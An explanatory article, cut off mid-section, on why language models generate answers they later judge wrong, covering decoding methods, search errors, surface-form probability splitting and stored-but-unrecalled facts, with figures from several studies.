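# Do sampling and decoding explain why language models generate answers they judge wrong?

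## How a model's answers and judgments are obtained

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can write an answer to a question, and it can also write a verdict on whether a proposed answer is right. A model may write one answer and then mark a different one as correct when a prompt lists several candidates. The judgment–generation gap is this mismatch between the model's free answer, which it writes without being shown candidates, and its endorsed answer, which it marks as correct or better when given candidates.

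The gap between a model's answers and its judgments matters when software has the model check its own work, as when a coding agent writes a patch and then reviews it. A language model computes probabilities for what might come next, and a separate decoding procedure uses them to produce text. The model may therefore have given substantial probability to the answer it endorses, but the procedure picked another.

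Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way. In their opening example, from September 2023, ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7+8 and then replied "False" to the prompt "7+8=15, True or False". They prompted a model for an answer, asked the same model about that answer in a second prompt, and counted how often the verdict agreed with the answer. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, was consistent in about 76% of cases, averaged over five tasks.

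In the simplest version of this test, a model that replied "correct" to everything would score 100%, whatever it had written before. Li and colleagues therefore randomized which reply counts as consistent, so that a model that always gives the same reply scores about 50%. For arithmetic, they asked the model for one correct and one incorrect answer to a problem such as 89541 − 9374, then showed it one of the two at random. A consistent model replies "True" to the answer it offered as correct and "False" to the one it offered as wrong. For trivia questions and for rewriting a sentence in a given style, they had the model choose between options A and B, and shuffled their order.

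Against that baseline, 76% is only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. Scores also varied widely by task. GPT-4 reached 95% on trivia but 52%, barely better than chance, on a task where it had to write in the voice of a persona whose beliefs clashed with the assignment. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for an advocate of gun control writing about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The model defends the right to bear arms, then attributes the text to an advocate of the amendment. It seems to have judged the text correctly after failing to write in the persona's voice.

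The 76% figure comes from older models. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran twelve tests of the same general kind on ten later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged over the models, agreement was 0.91 when a model had to list attributes for an example, at least one of them false, and then confirm that they did not all hold. It was −0.08, about chance, when a model had to give a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. The gap therefore persists in later models, but its size varies too much between tasks for a single percentage to describe it.

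### From probabilities to text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the model's whole output for the step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that the model does not identify a "best" word, and that choosing one is a separate decision.

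The probability of a complete answer follows by multiplication. If the answer a to a question q consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one token given the question and everything written so far.

Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many methods now in use, but a few basic ones are enough to follow the dispute. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It is deterministic and can miss the mode, which is the single most probable complete answer. Suppose someone asks a model for a large city in California, and the first token is "San" with probability 0.6 or "Los" with probability 0.4. After "San", the next token is "Francisco" with probability 0.55 or "Diego" with probability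 0.45. After "Los", it is "Angeles" with probability 0.95. Greedy decoding starts with "San" and writes "San Francisco", whose total probability is 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The mode is "Los Angeles", with a total probability of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

There are far too many possible strings to check them all for the most probable one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, note that an exact search is intractable and that the usual substitute is beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts at once. They also found that beam search produces bland text that gets stuck in loops on open-ended writing, so highly probable text is not necessarily good writing, at least for long passages.

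The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token is probable. The dart hits the longest piece most often, but not every time. Sampling token by token produces each complete answer with exactly the probability given by the product formula, so an answer with probability 0.38 appears in about 38% of samples.

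Two settings commonly modify how a token is drawn. One is temperature, written T, which rescales the token probabilities before the draw. Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and the results are divided by their sum so that they again add up to 1. This doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

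Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, excludes the long tail of improbable tokens. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95, and rescales their probabilities. Top-k sampling is a cruder method that keeps a fixed number of tokens. Without such a cutoff, a small chance of drawing from the tail at each step adds up over a long text. In Aboulalaâ's example, the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, plain sampling is almost certain to draw from it at least once, and all later text builds on that token.

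### Asking for a judgment

The most direct way to get a judgment is to show the model a question and a proposed answer and ask, yes or no, whether the answer is correct. Since a model may lean towards "yes", careful studies also ask about wrong answers. For example, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested whether each model accepted a true value and rejected a corrupted one, then averaged the two success rates, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%.

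A forced choice lists the candidates under letters and asks the model for one letter. This is easier in one respect, because the model only has to rank the options against each other. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy fell sharply when they replaced one option with "none of the above". A model can therefore pick the best of three candidates without being able to tell whether any of them is right, so an endorsement from a forced choice is weaker evidence than it looks.

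Both methods end in a word or a letter, so the judgment passes through decoding too. P(True) avoids this by using the model's probabilities directly. Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read off the probabilities of the two options without generating any text. Later work often uses the probability of the token "True" instead. These probabilities show how strongly the model favors one option, which a single verdict does not. At a P(True) of 0.55, greedy decoding replies "True" every time, while sampling at temperature 1 replies "False" in 45% of cases. P(True) can still be wrong, because the model can misjudge the answer.

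### Scoring and counting answers

Log-probability scoring also works without generating text. It ranks a given set of candidate answers by the probability the model assigns to each. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logarithms, which give the method its name, turns that product into a sum. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses both this score and a version that corrects for length by averaging over tokens. The two scores can rank answers differently. An answer of two tokens at 0.5 each has probability 0.25, while an answer of four tokens at 0.6 each has only about 0.13. The plain score ranks the short answer first, but the length-corrected score ranks the long one first because each of its tokens is more probable.

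Log-probability scoring and P(True) both use the model's probabilities, but log-probability scoring measures how likely the model is to write an answer, while P(True) measures how likely it is to judge that answer true. The judgment–generation gap can appear as a mismatch between these two measures, before any decoding takes place.

When answers can be checked, researchers can count successes. Pass@1 is the chance that one sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. The standard reference, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), tested programs by running them. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program worked for 70.2% of the problems. For a single question with success probability p, all k samples fail with probability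 (1 − p)^k, so pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, 2026). Estimating pass@k over a whole benchmark takes more care.

Outsiders cannot make some of these measurements. In OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces an error message stating that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, and the thread *GPT-5 models* reproduces one stating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before the answer, so the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning that might have come first. In practice, researchers can only estimate that average by sampling.

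### One question, three answers

Suppose a model is asked who the third president of the United States was. It gives "Adams" probability 0.5, "Jefferson" 0.3 and "Monroe" 0.2, and each name is a single token. When a prompt lists the three names, the model always selects Jefferson, the correct answer. The table shows how often the model would write each name under different decoding settings, and how likely ten samples are to include Jefferson.

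| Decoding | Adams | Jefferson | Monroe | Jefferson in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 93% |
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 97% |
| Temperature 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% | 98% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.75 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 99% |

The temperature rows come from the rule above. At temperature 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the probabilities become proportional to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and Jefferson's share is 0.09 / 0.38, or about 24%. At temperature 2, the exponent is one half, and taking square roots instead gives about 32%. With top-p at 0.75, Monroe is dropped because Adams and Jefferson have a combined probability of 0.8, which exceeds the threshold, and their probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The chance of getting Jefferson at least once in ten samples at temperature 1 is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%.

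The model is the same in every row, but greedy decoding would show it contradicting its own judgment every time, one sample at temperature 1 would show a contradiction 70% of the time, and ten samples would almost always include the answer it endorses. Raising the temperature never brings Jefferson's share above one third, and Adams stays ahead at every setting. The calculation is more complicated for answers of several tokens, because temperature acts on each token in turn rather than on the whole answer.

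The example also assumes that the model gives the endorsed answer a reasonable probability. If Jefferson had a one-in-a-million chance, ten samples would almost certainly not include that answer. The gap would then need another explanation, and four have been proposed.

A model may generate an answer it judges wrong because the decoding procedure fails to pick the answer it endorses, even though that answer has substantial probability in the model's output distribution, perhaps more than any other. Alternatively, the model may store the endorsed answer but rarely recall it when given only the question, so that even a large number of samples may not contain it. Judging and generating may also draw on different knowledge, so that a model can recognise an answer it cannot produce. Or the model may have no answer that it favours stably across ways of asking, and each way of asking produces its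 own result.

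## The view that decoding misses an answer the model favours

On this view, the model already assigns the highest probability to the answer it endorses, but the decoding procedure fails to find it. A judging prompt shows the model each candidate answer in full, whereas greedy decoding compares only single next tokens. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable answer if one of that answer's tokens is not the most probable at its step. Greedy decoding is still widely used, as Wang and colleagues note.

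Decoding can miss the answer a model favours in two ways. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it may miss the most probable full answer, as when it writes "San Francisco" instead of "Los Angeles". The answer's probability may also be split between different strings, such as "Saint" and "St". Suppose the right answer has two single-token forms with probability 0.3 each, and a wrong answer has one form with 0.4. The right answer has 0.6 in total, yet greedy decoding writes the wrong one every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would write the right answer 60% of the time, but this falls to 53% at temperature 0.5 and 39% at 0.25. A forced choice lists the right answer once, under one letter, so its probability is no longer split between forms.

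This view is attractive because it needs to assume only one body of knowledge in the model. It also makes a testable prediction that better decoding should recover the answer the model endorses. However, most of the relevant experiments don't ask the model to judge answers. They compare the generated answer with the correct one, so they show whether the correct answer was probable enough to be chosen and give only indirect evidence about endorsed answers.

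### When the most probable output is empty

A search error occurs when decoding fails to return the mode. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) counted search errors exactly for a model that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. Greedy decoding missed the mode for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search missed it for 57.7% when it kept ten partial translations at a time, and for 53.6% when it kept a hundred.

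Counting the misses required finding the true mode. Exact search can do this because every added token lowers a text's probability. For example, once beam search has found a complete translation with probability 0.01, no partial translation below 0.01 can beat it, so the exact search can drop that partial translation and all its continuations. This is slow, but it is guaranteed to find the mode.

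Exact search produced much worse translations than greedy decoding, although it should have found better ones if greedy decoding were missing them. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, greedy decoding reached 29.3, beam search 30.3 and exact search 2.1. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode (the model's most probable output) was an empty translation, in which the model ends the text at once. This was true of almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. A stronger model still had empty modes for 25.8% of the sentences.

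A blank translation can be the most probable output because a sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. A translation of twenty tokens with probability 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.01. A blank translation requires only the end token, so it is more probable if that token has a probability of 0.02. It would be odd to call the blank the model's preferred translation, so the most probable output need not be what a model "prefers".

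Search errors also did little harm to scores once length was fixed. On about half of the test set, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as the one from beam search, and both methods scored 37.0. Exact search scored 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human translation.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the problem is the mode, the single most probable output, and not the model. A sentence has so many acceptable translations that even the most probable one has a tiny share of the probability, and which string ranks first is close to arbitrary. For sentences similar to the training data, 1,000 random samples covered only 16.4% to 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. Blank translations appeared for only 7.2% to 29.1% of these sentences, and then only about once in the 1,000 samples.

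Their alternative is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples a set of translations and keeps the one most similar, on average, to the others. With 30 samples, it beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala but did worse for German on new text. The reasoning comes from decision theory. Aboulalaâ points out that choosing the mode is right only if nothing but an exact match earns credit. If any wording of the right answer earns full credit, the best choice is the answer with the highest total probability across its wordings.

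Even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode (its most probable output), and the more acceptable answers there are, the less noise in the training data this takes. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a sentence with 20 equally good translations, and training data in which a fraction ε of the examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation then has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so the good ones are more probable as long as ε is below one third. A scientific paper might have 2^100 equally good abstracts, and then each of the ten bad outputs is more probable than any good one once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

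Training choices also affect how often the mode is empty. *Label smoothing* trains a model to keep a little probability on every token. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) found that removing it, or adding synthetic sentence pairs to the training data, made empty modes much rarer and in one case almost eliminated them.

The problem is smallest for short factual answers. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the exact modes of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, on 1,000 prompts and found that 70.7% were empty. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, 16% and 7.7% were empty. The prompts for which LLaMA's mode was not empty were mostly factual questions with a single answer. Probability is also concentrated on fewer answers when the answers are short. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples per quiz question and found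 that 30–50% repeated an earlier sample when answers had two to four tokens, compared with about 17% when they had eight or more. Short factual questions are therefore the fairest test of whether decoding misses the answer a model favours.

### When surface forms split an answer's probability

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, ran such a test on 18 open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Nine were instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests, and nine were base models without that training. Each model answered 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, which contains quiz questions, and NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google. All models used greedy decoding.

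Yeom and colleagues asked how much probability the right answer had at the moment the model began to write. Concept mass is the probability of an answer added up over its surface forms, and they measured it at the first token. If S is the set of tokens that can begin an accepted name for the right answer c, the concept mass for question q is

M(c | q) = Σ P(v | q), summed over every token v in S.

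The datasets typically list 5 to 20 accepted names per question. After adding variants with different capitalisation and spacing, Yeom and colleagues usually had 12 to 20 first tokens in S.

The paper's main example is a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The forms of the right answer had a combined probability, or concept mass, of 0.501, most of it on "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). The token "Mos", which begins "Moscow", had 0.312. Greedy decoding therefore wrote "Mos", although the right answer had more probability in total.

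Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2. Among the instruction-tuned models, commitment failures made up 16% of errors at the small end and 47% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the share rose with size in both families. The trend also held at a cutoff of 0.4, with the share rising from 6.5% in the smallest Qwen model to 37.4% in the largest Llama. Taken at face value, these results suggest that in nearly half of its factual errors, a large model had the right answer but failed to select it.

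### What the headline figure counts

In about 80% of these cases, the first token could begin the right answer, and the text went wrong later. For example, the right answer might be Adam Smith, and the model writes "Adam" and continues with "Levine". Probability on "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favoured Smith, because every other Adam's name begins with the same token. If an accepted name starts with "The", then "The" also counts as a token that could begin the right answer. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their measure cannot separate the probability of the right answer from that of a rival with the same beginning.

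Their own figures for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model show how large this problem is. On 840 questions, the first tokens of the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.8, so no rival token could have had more than 0.2. The model still got about 31% of these questions wrong. A combined first-token probability of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model gives the right answer an 80% probability.

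Some of these answers may be correct but marked wrong. In the two largest tuned models, 77% and 83% of the answers that diverged late matched an accepted name for the first two tokens. Yeom and colleagues give the example of "George Washington Carver" where the answer is George Washington. But they graded responses by substring matching, which usually means checking whether the response contains an accepted name. If they did that, this example would pass as correct, so the answers marked wrong must be of a different kind. Some could be right answers in a wording that the list of accepted names lacks.

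The cleaner test uses only errors in which the model gave the right answer a concept mass of at least 0.2 and then wrote a first token that could not begin that answer. Yeom and colleagues call these errors first-token selection failures. These failures account for 2.9% to 10.2% of the tuned models' errors and occur on 81 to 178 of the 3,000 questions. Fixing all of them would raise accuracy by at most about six percentage points. The table gives figures from Yeom and colleagues for six of the nine tuned models. Its last column divides the probability of the wrong token by the total concept mass of the right answer.

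| Instruction-tuned model | Errors in 3,000 questions | Concept mass at least 0.2 | First-token selection failures | Wrong token ÷ right concept (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.8 billion | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% | 1.13 |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% | 1.42 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% | 1.65 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% | 1.13 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% | 1.41 |
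| Llama, 70 billion | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% | 1.45 |

### When the wrong token is simply more probable

A model can give the right answer a concept mass of 0.2 and still favour a wrong one. The median ratio is above 1 in every tuned model, so in at least half of the selection failures a single wrong token was more probable than all forms of the right answer combined. In those cases, greedy decoding wrote the answer the model favoured. The right answer was the favourite in at most half of the selection failures, or about 5% of errors even in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The true share is probably lower, because the wrong answer may also have several surface forms.

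This count could also miss some cases that fit the decoding view. If the model spreads its probability over very many answers, the right one might be the most probable even with a probability below 0.2. And if the right answer and the one greedy decoding wrote diverge after a shared first token, the complete right answer might still be more probable. Yeom and colleagues did not measure the probabilities of complete answers, so the number of cases of either kind is unknown.

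One attempted fix had the decoder merge similar tokens among the top 50 and choose the group with the highest total probability, instead of the most probable single token. In the largest tuned Llama and Qwen models, this recovered 2.4% and 1.8% of the selection failures, or about four and two questions out of 3,000. In the base versions of the same models it recovered 5.7% and 6.7%, still only about twelve and eight questions. A better grouping might recover more, since a rule that merges "Saint" with "saint" could still leave "C" on its own. But it could not help where a single wrong token is more probable than all the right answer's tokens combined.

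Split probability is mostly a problem of small models and base models. In the largest tuned models, one surface form typically held 99% or more of the right answer's concept mass, so counting the other forms would add almost nothing. In the base versions, the figures were 81% and 76%. In selection failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the tuned Llama models, but stayed near 0.30 at almost every size in the base models. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning concentrates probability on one answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

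In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the right answer had much weaker support in selection failures than when the model answered correctly. Its concept mass was about 0.26 in the failures and about 0.79 in the correct answers. These figures, from an appendix, correct their abstract, which describes the failures as cases where the right answer had as much support as in successful answers, only spread over more forms.

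This makes the decoding view hard to defend for large tuned models, at least on short factual questions. The right answer is sometimes the second most probable, with enough probability that sampling would sometimes produce it. But if the model favours that answer when asked to judge, its judgement disagrees with its generation probabilities, which favour a different answer. Decoding can't explain this disagreement, because it exists before any decoding takes place.

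For longer answers, the evidence conflicts. Yeom and colleagues also had the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answer in full sentences and measured concept mass at the point where the answer begins within the sentence. The main text reports an average of 0.77 on the right answer when the model went on to write a wrong one. The appendix reports almost no mass on the right answer in such cases, at any point in the sentence, for the same experiment. Until someone reconciles these two reports, the results hold only for short answers.

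### Branching at the first token

Early support for the decoding view came from reasoning problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models plain questions without asking them to reason. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, continues greedily from each of the ten most probable first tokens, then selects one of the ten responses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's base model PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, and that of the smaller Mistral-7B from 9.9% to 25.1%.

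Many of the alternative responses contained reasoning that the greedy response lacked. Asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, the model answered "odd" under greedy decoding. When it started from the fourth most probable first token instead, it gave the year, 1964, and then called it even.

To choose among the ten, Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in the final answer. For each token of the answer, they took the probability p₁ of the most probable token and p₂ of the runner-up, and averaged the difference:

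Δ = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂), summed over the n tokens of the answer.

The greedy response about Cage had a Δ of 0.117, so the model gave two tokens nearly equal probability. The response that began with the year had a Δ of 0.949.

However, the better responses were usually not more probable as strings. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, greedy decoding with PaLM-2 Large solved 44%. Choosing the most probable of the ten responses solved 37%, and correcting for length raised that to 51%. Choosing by Δ solved 72%. Beam search, which looks for more probable strings than greedy decoding finds, scored 6.7% with Mistral-7B, below the greedy result.

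Choosing the most common answer would not have worked reliably either. In one problem, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price, and the task is to find the total for 16 glasses. The greedy response and most of the alternatives gave $60. The response that began with the tenth most probable first token worked through the calculation and reached the correct total of $64, with a Δ of 0.994.

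Chain-of-thought decoding finds answers that greedy decoding misses, but neither of the two routes explains why. Once the model has written out "1964", it can state whether that number is even or odd, but it did not favour the right answer before then. A defender of the decoding view could reply that high confidence at the end of a response is a better sign of what the model favours than the probability of starting that response. That is a reasonable use of "favours", but it makes the favoured answer depend on text the model has not yet written and usually would not write.

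Wang and Zhou found that, with this method, PaLM-2 Large could produce correct reasoning for problems that needed one or two steps but struggled with three or more. Branching also helps less after instruction tuning, because tuning teaches models to write out their steps unprompted. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the gain from branching was 15.2 points in the base model and 7.0 in the tuned one. The tuned PaLM-2 Large reached 67.8% with greedy decoding alone, slightly more than the base model reached with branching.

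*GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that the first token is often too early to branch, because the alternatives tend to collapse into clusters of similar wrong reasoning. Its method picks first tokens further apart in the ranking, then branches again at the first point in each response where the model's confidence dips. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the correct answer to test whether a model has stored a fact that it fails to recall.

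## The view that the answer is stored but rarely recalled

When asked for the third president, a model may give Jefferson almost no probability, yet still pick Jefferson from a list. In that case, neither greedy decoding nor sampling is likely to produce the name, and changing the temperature does little to help. On the recall view, the model still stores the fact in its parameters, the numbers set during training. It fails to recall the fact from the question alone but recalls it when the prompt contains the answer.

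This view would explain the judgment–generation gap without assuming two bodies of knowledge. The judging prompt supplies a name, so the model only has to check the link between that name and the question. Similarly, people with a word on the tip of their tongue can't produce it but recognise it as soon as someone says it. Several researchers in this area make this comparison, though it is only an analogy.

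To support this view, an experiment has to show that a model stores an answer that is nearly absent from its output distribution. Repeated sampling can show that the answer is nearly absent. Showing that the model stores it is much harder, because researchers can only find out by giving the model something beyond the plain question, such as a candidate answer or the opening of one. The added information might supply the answer rather than reveal that the model already stored it.

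### Right answers missing from a thousand samples

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. They chose questions whose answers are hard to guess: who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. For each question, they generated the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and had another model mark each answer right or wrong. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong.

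They define knowledge by ranking. For one question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge K is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

K depends on the score, so the same model can count as knowing a fact under one score but not under another. Three of the four scores came from the model's token probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True). The fourth came from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones.

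One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B scored two correct and four incorrect answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
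| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gave a higher average K than the other three scores for every model and every kind of question. P(True) was always second, and the probe's lead over it averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. These models were therefore better at judging answers than at assigning high probability to the right ones, so the judgment–generation gap was present before any decoding.

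When the true answer was missing from the samples, Gekhman and colleagues added it to the candidates. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong answer, although the model had not written it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that.

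This is strong evidence that the answers were out of reach, but weaker evidence that the model recognised them, because the ranking came from a probe and not from the model's own judgement. In the Volvo example, the model gave BMW Group and Volvo Buses the same P(True), so its own scores did not favour the right answer over the wrong one. Researchers also disagree about how much a probe adds to the model's own logits. In addition, the correct answer was added from a database, while the model generated the other answers, some of which may be invented names. A probe that had learned to prefer real names would rank the correct answer first even if the model did not link it to the question.

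### What greedy search costs and what recall costs

Gekhman and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing one answer from the 1,000 samples. Their accuracy figures, averaged over the three models, show roughly how much of the problem each explanation accounts for.

| Choice of answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample at temperature 1 | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
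| Probe's choice among the sampled answers | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

Greedy decoding and picking the most probable sampled answer both aim at the mode, the most probable complete answer. Greedy decoding can miss it, but a thousand samples rarely will, since even an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from only about four in 100,000 sets of that size. Picking the most probable sample therefore comes close to an exact search for the mode, and its 1.1-point gain is the loss from greedy search alone. Because the comparison ranks single strings, it leaves out any loss from probability being split among different wordings of the same answer, which concept mass would capture.

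The later steps leave the search unchanged. Using the probe to rerank the same answers adds another 1.4 points. Adding the true answer gains 8.3 more, and only this step introduces answers that the models hardly ever generate. By this measure, these models lose over seven times as many points to recall failures as to greedy search.

Both effects are small compared with the total number of errors. Greedy decoding was wrong on 78.8% of the questions. On 68% of the questions, the probe chose a wrong answer even with the true one among the candidates, so for most of these there is no sign that the model knew the answer.

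The last row is weaker evidence for the decoding view than it might seem. The samples contained a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, but in about half of those cases neither the model's probabilities nor the probe ranked a right answer first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of these right answers were guesses, which is plausible because a model given a thousand attempts at naming a manufacturer could name the right one by chance.

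Decoding matters more when a system samples. A single sample at temperature 1 was right on 13.3% of the questions, nine percentage points less often than the most probable answer. For a chatbot that runs at this setting, random sampling lowers accuracy about as much as recall failures do.

The balance also differs between models. Adding the true answer raised the probe's accuracy by 11.9 points for Mistral-7B but by only 3.9 for Gemma, the model with the largest gap between the probe and the other scores. All three models are small by current standards, and larger models store many more facts.

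### Facts that a model can complete but not recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Outsiders can't read the activations of such models, so the test relies on behaviour alone. A model *encodes* a fact if it can produce it after reading the passage that leads up to it, typically about 100 words long. One passage about the Scottish band Love and Money names three founders who came from the band Friends Again and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A second version ends with a question about the bassist instead. The model passes if more than half of its eight responses to either version, sampled at temperature 1, are right.

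The model counts as *knowing* the fact if it can answer four questions without the passage, again getting more than half of its responses right on each. Two are direct questions that ask for the bassist in different words, and two are reverse questions that name the bassist and ask for the band.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Larger models improve mostly by encoding more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

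The difference between storing and recalling is clearest for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) attributes errors on rare facts to missing knowledge instead. It examines wrong answers that models gave with a probability of at least 0.95 and measures the rank of the right answer's first token. The median rank was 5 or 6 for common facts, but the right token ranked much lower for obscure ones. A low rank is consistent with both readings, because a fact that the model stores but can't recall would also rank low. A high rank is weak evidence too, since a model that gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.95 leaves at most 0.05 for all the others.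 The completion test is more informative because the model produces the fact when given the passage. Each reading may also be right for different models, since Calderon and colleagues found that small models encode far fewer rare facts than popular facts.

The reverse questions come closest to the judgment–generation gap. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. When Calderon and colleagues offered four options for the same questions, the disadvantage disappeared. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could apparently recognise answers that they could not recall. Eliminating wrong options may explain part of this. In the paper's example, the question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong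 options is Friends Again.

The figure of 25–33% overstates how often the answer is missing from the output distribution. A model that writes the right answer in three of eight samples fails the question, even though a few more samples would very probably include it. The definitions also widen the gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known, because a model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests but knows it only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test and question would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. In practice, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, so the real distortion is smaller. GPT-5's score on direct questions is less affected by this problem, and by that measure recall still fails for about 17% of the encoded facts.

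### Supplying the first token

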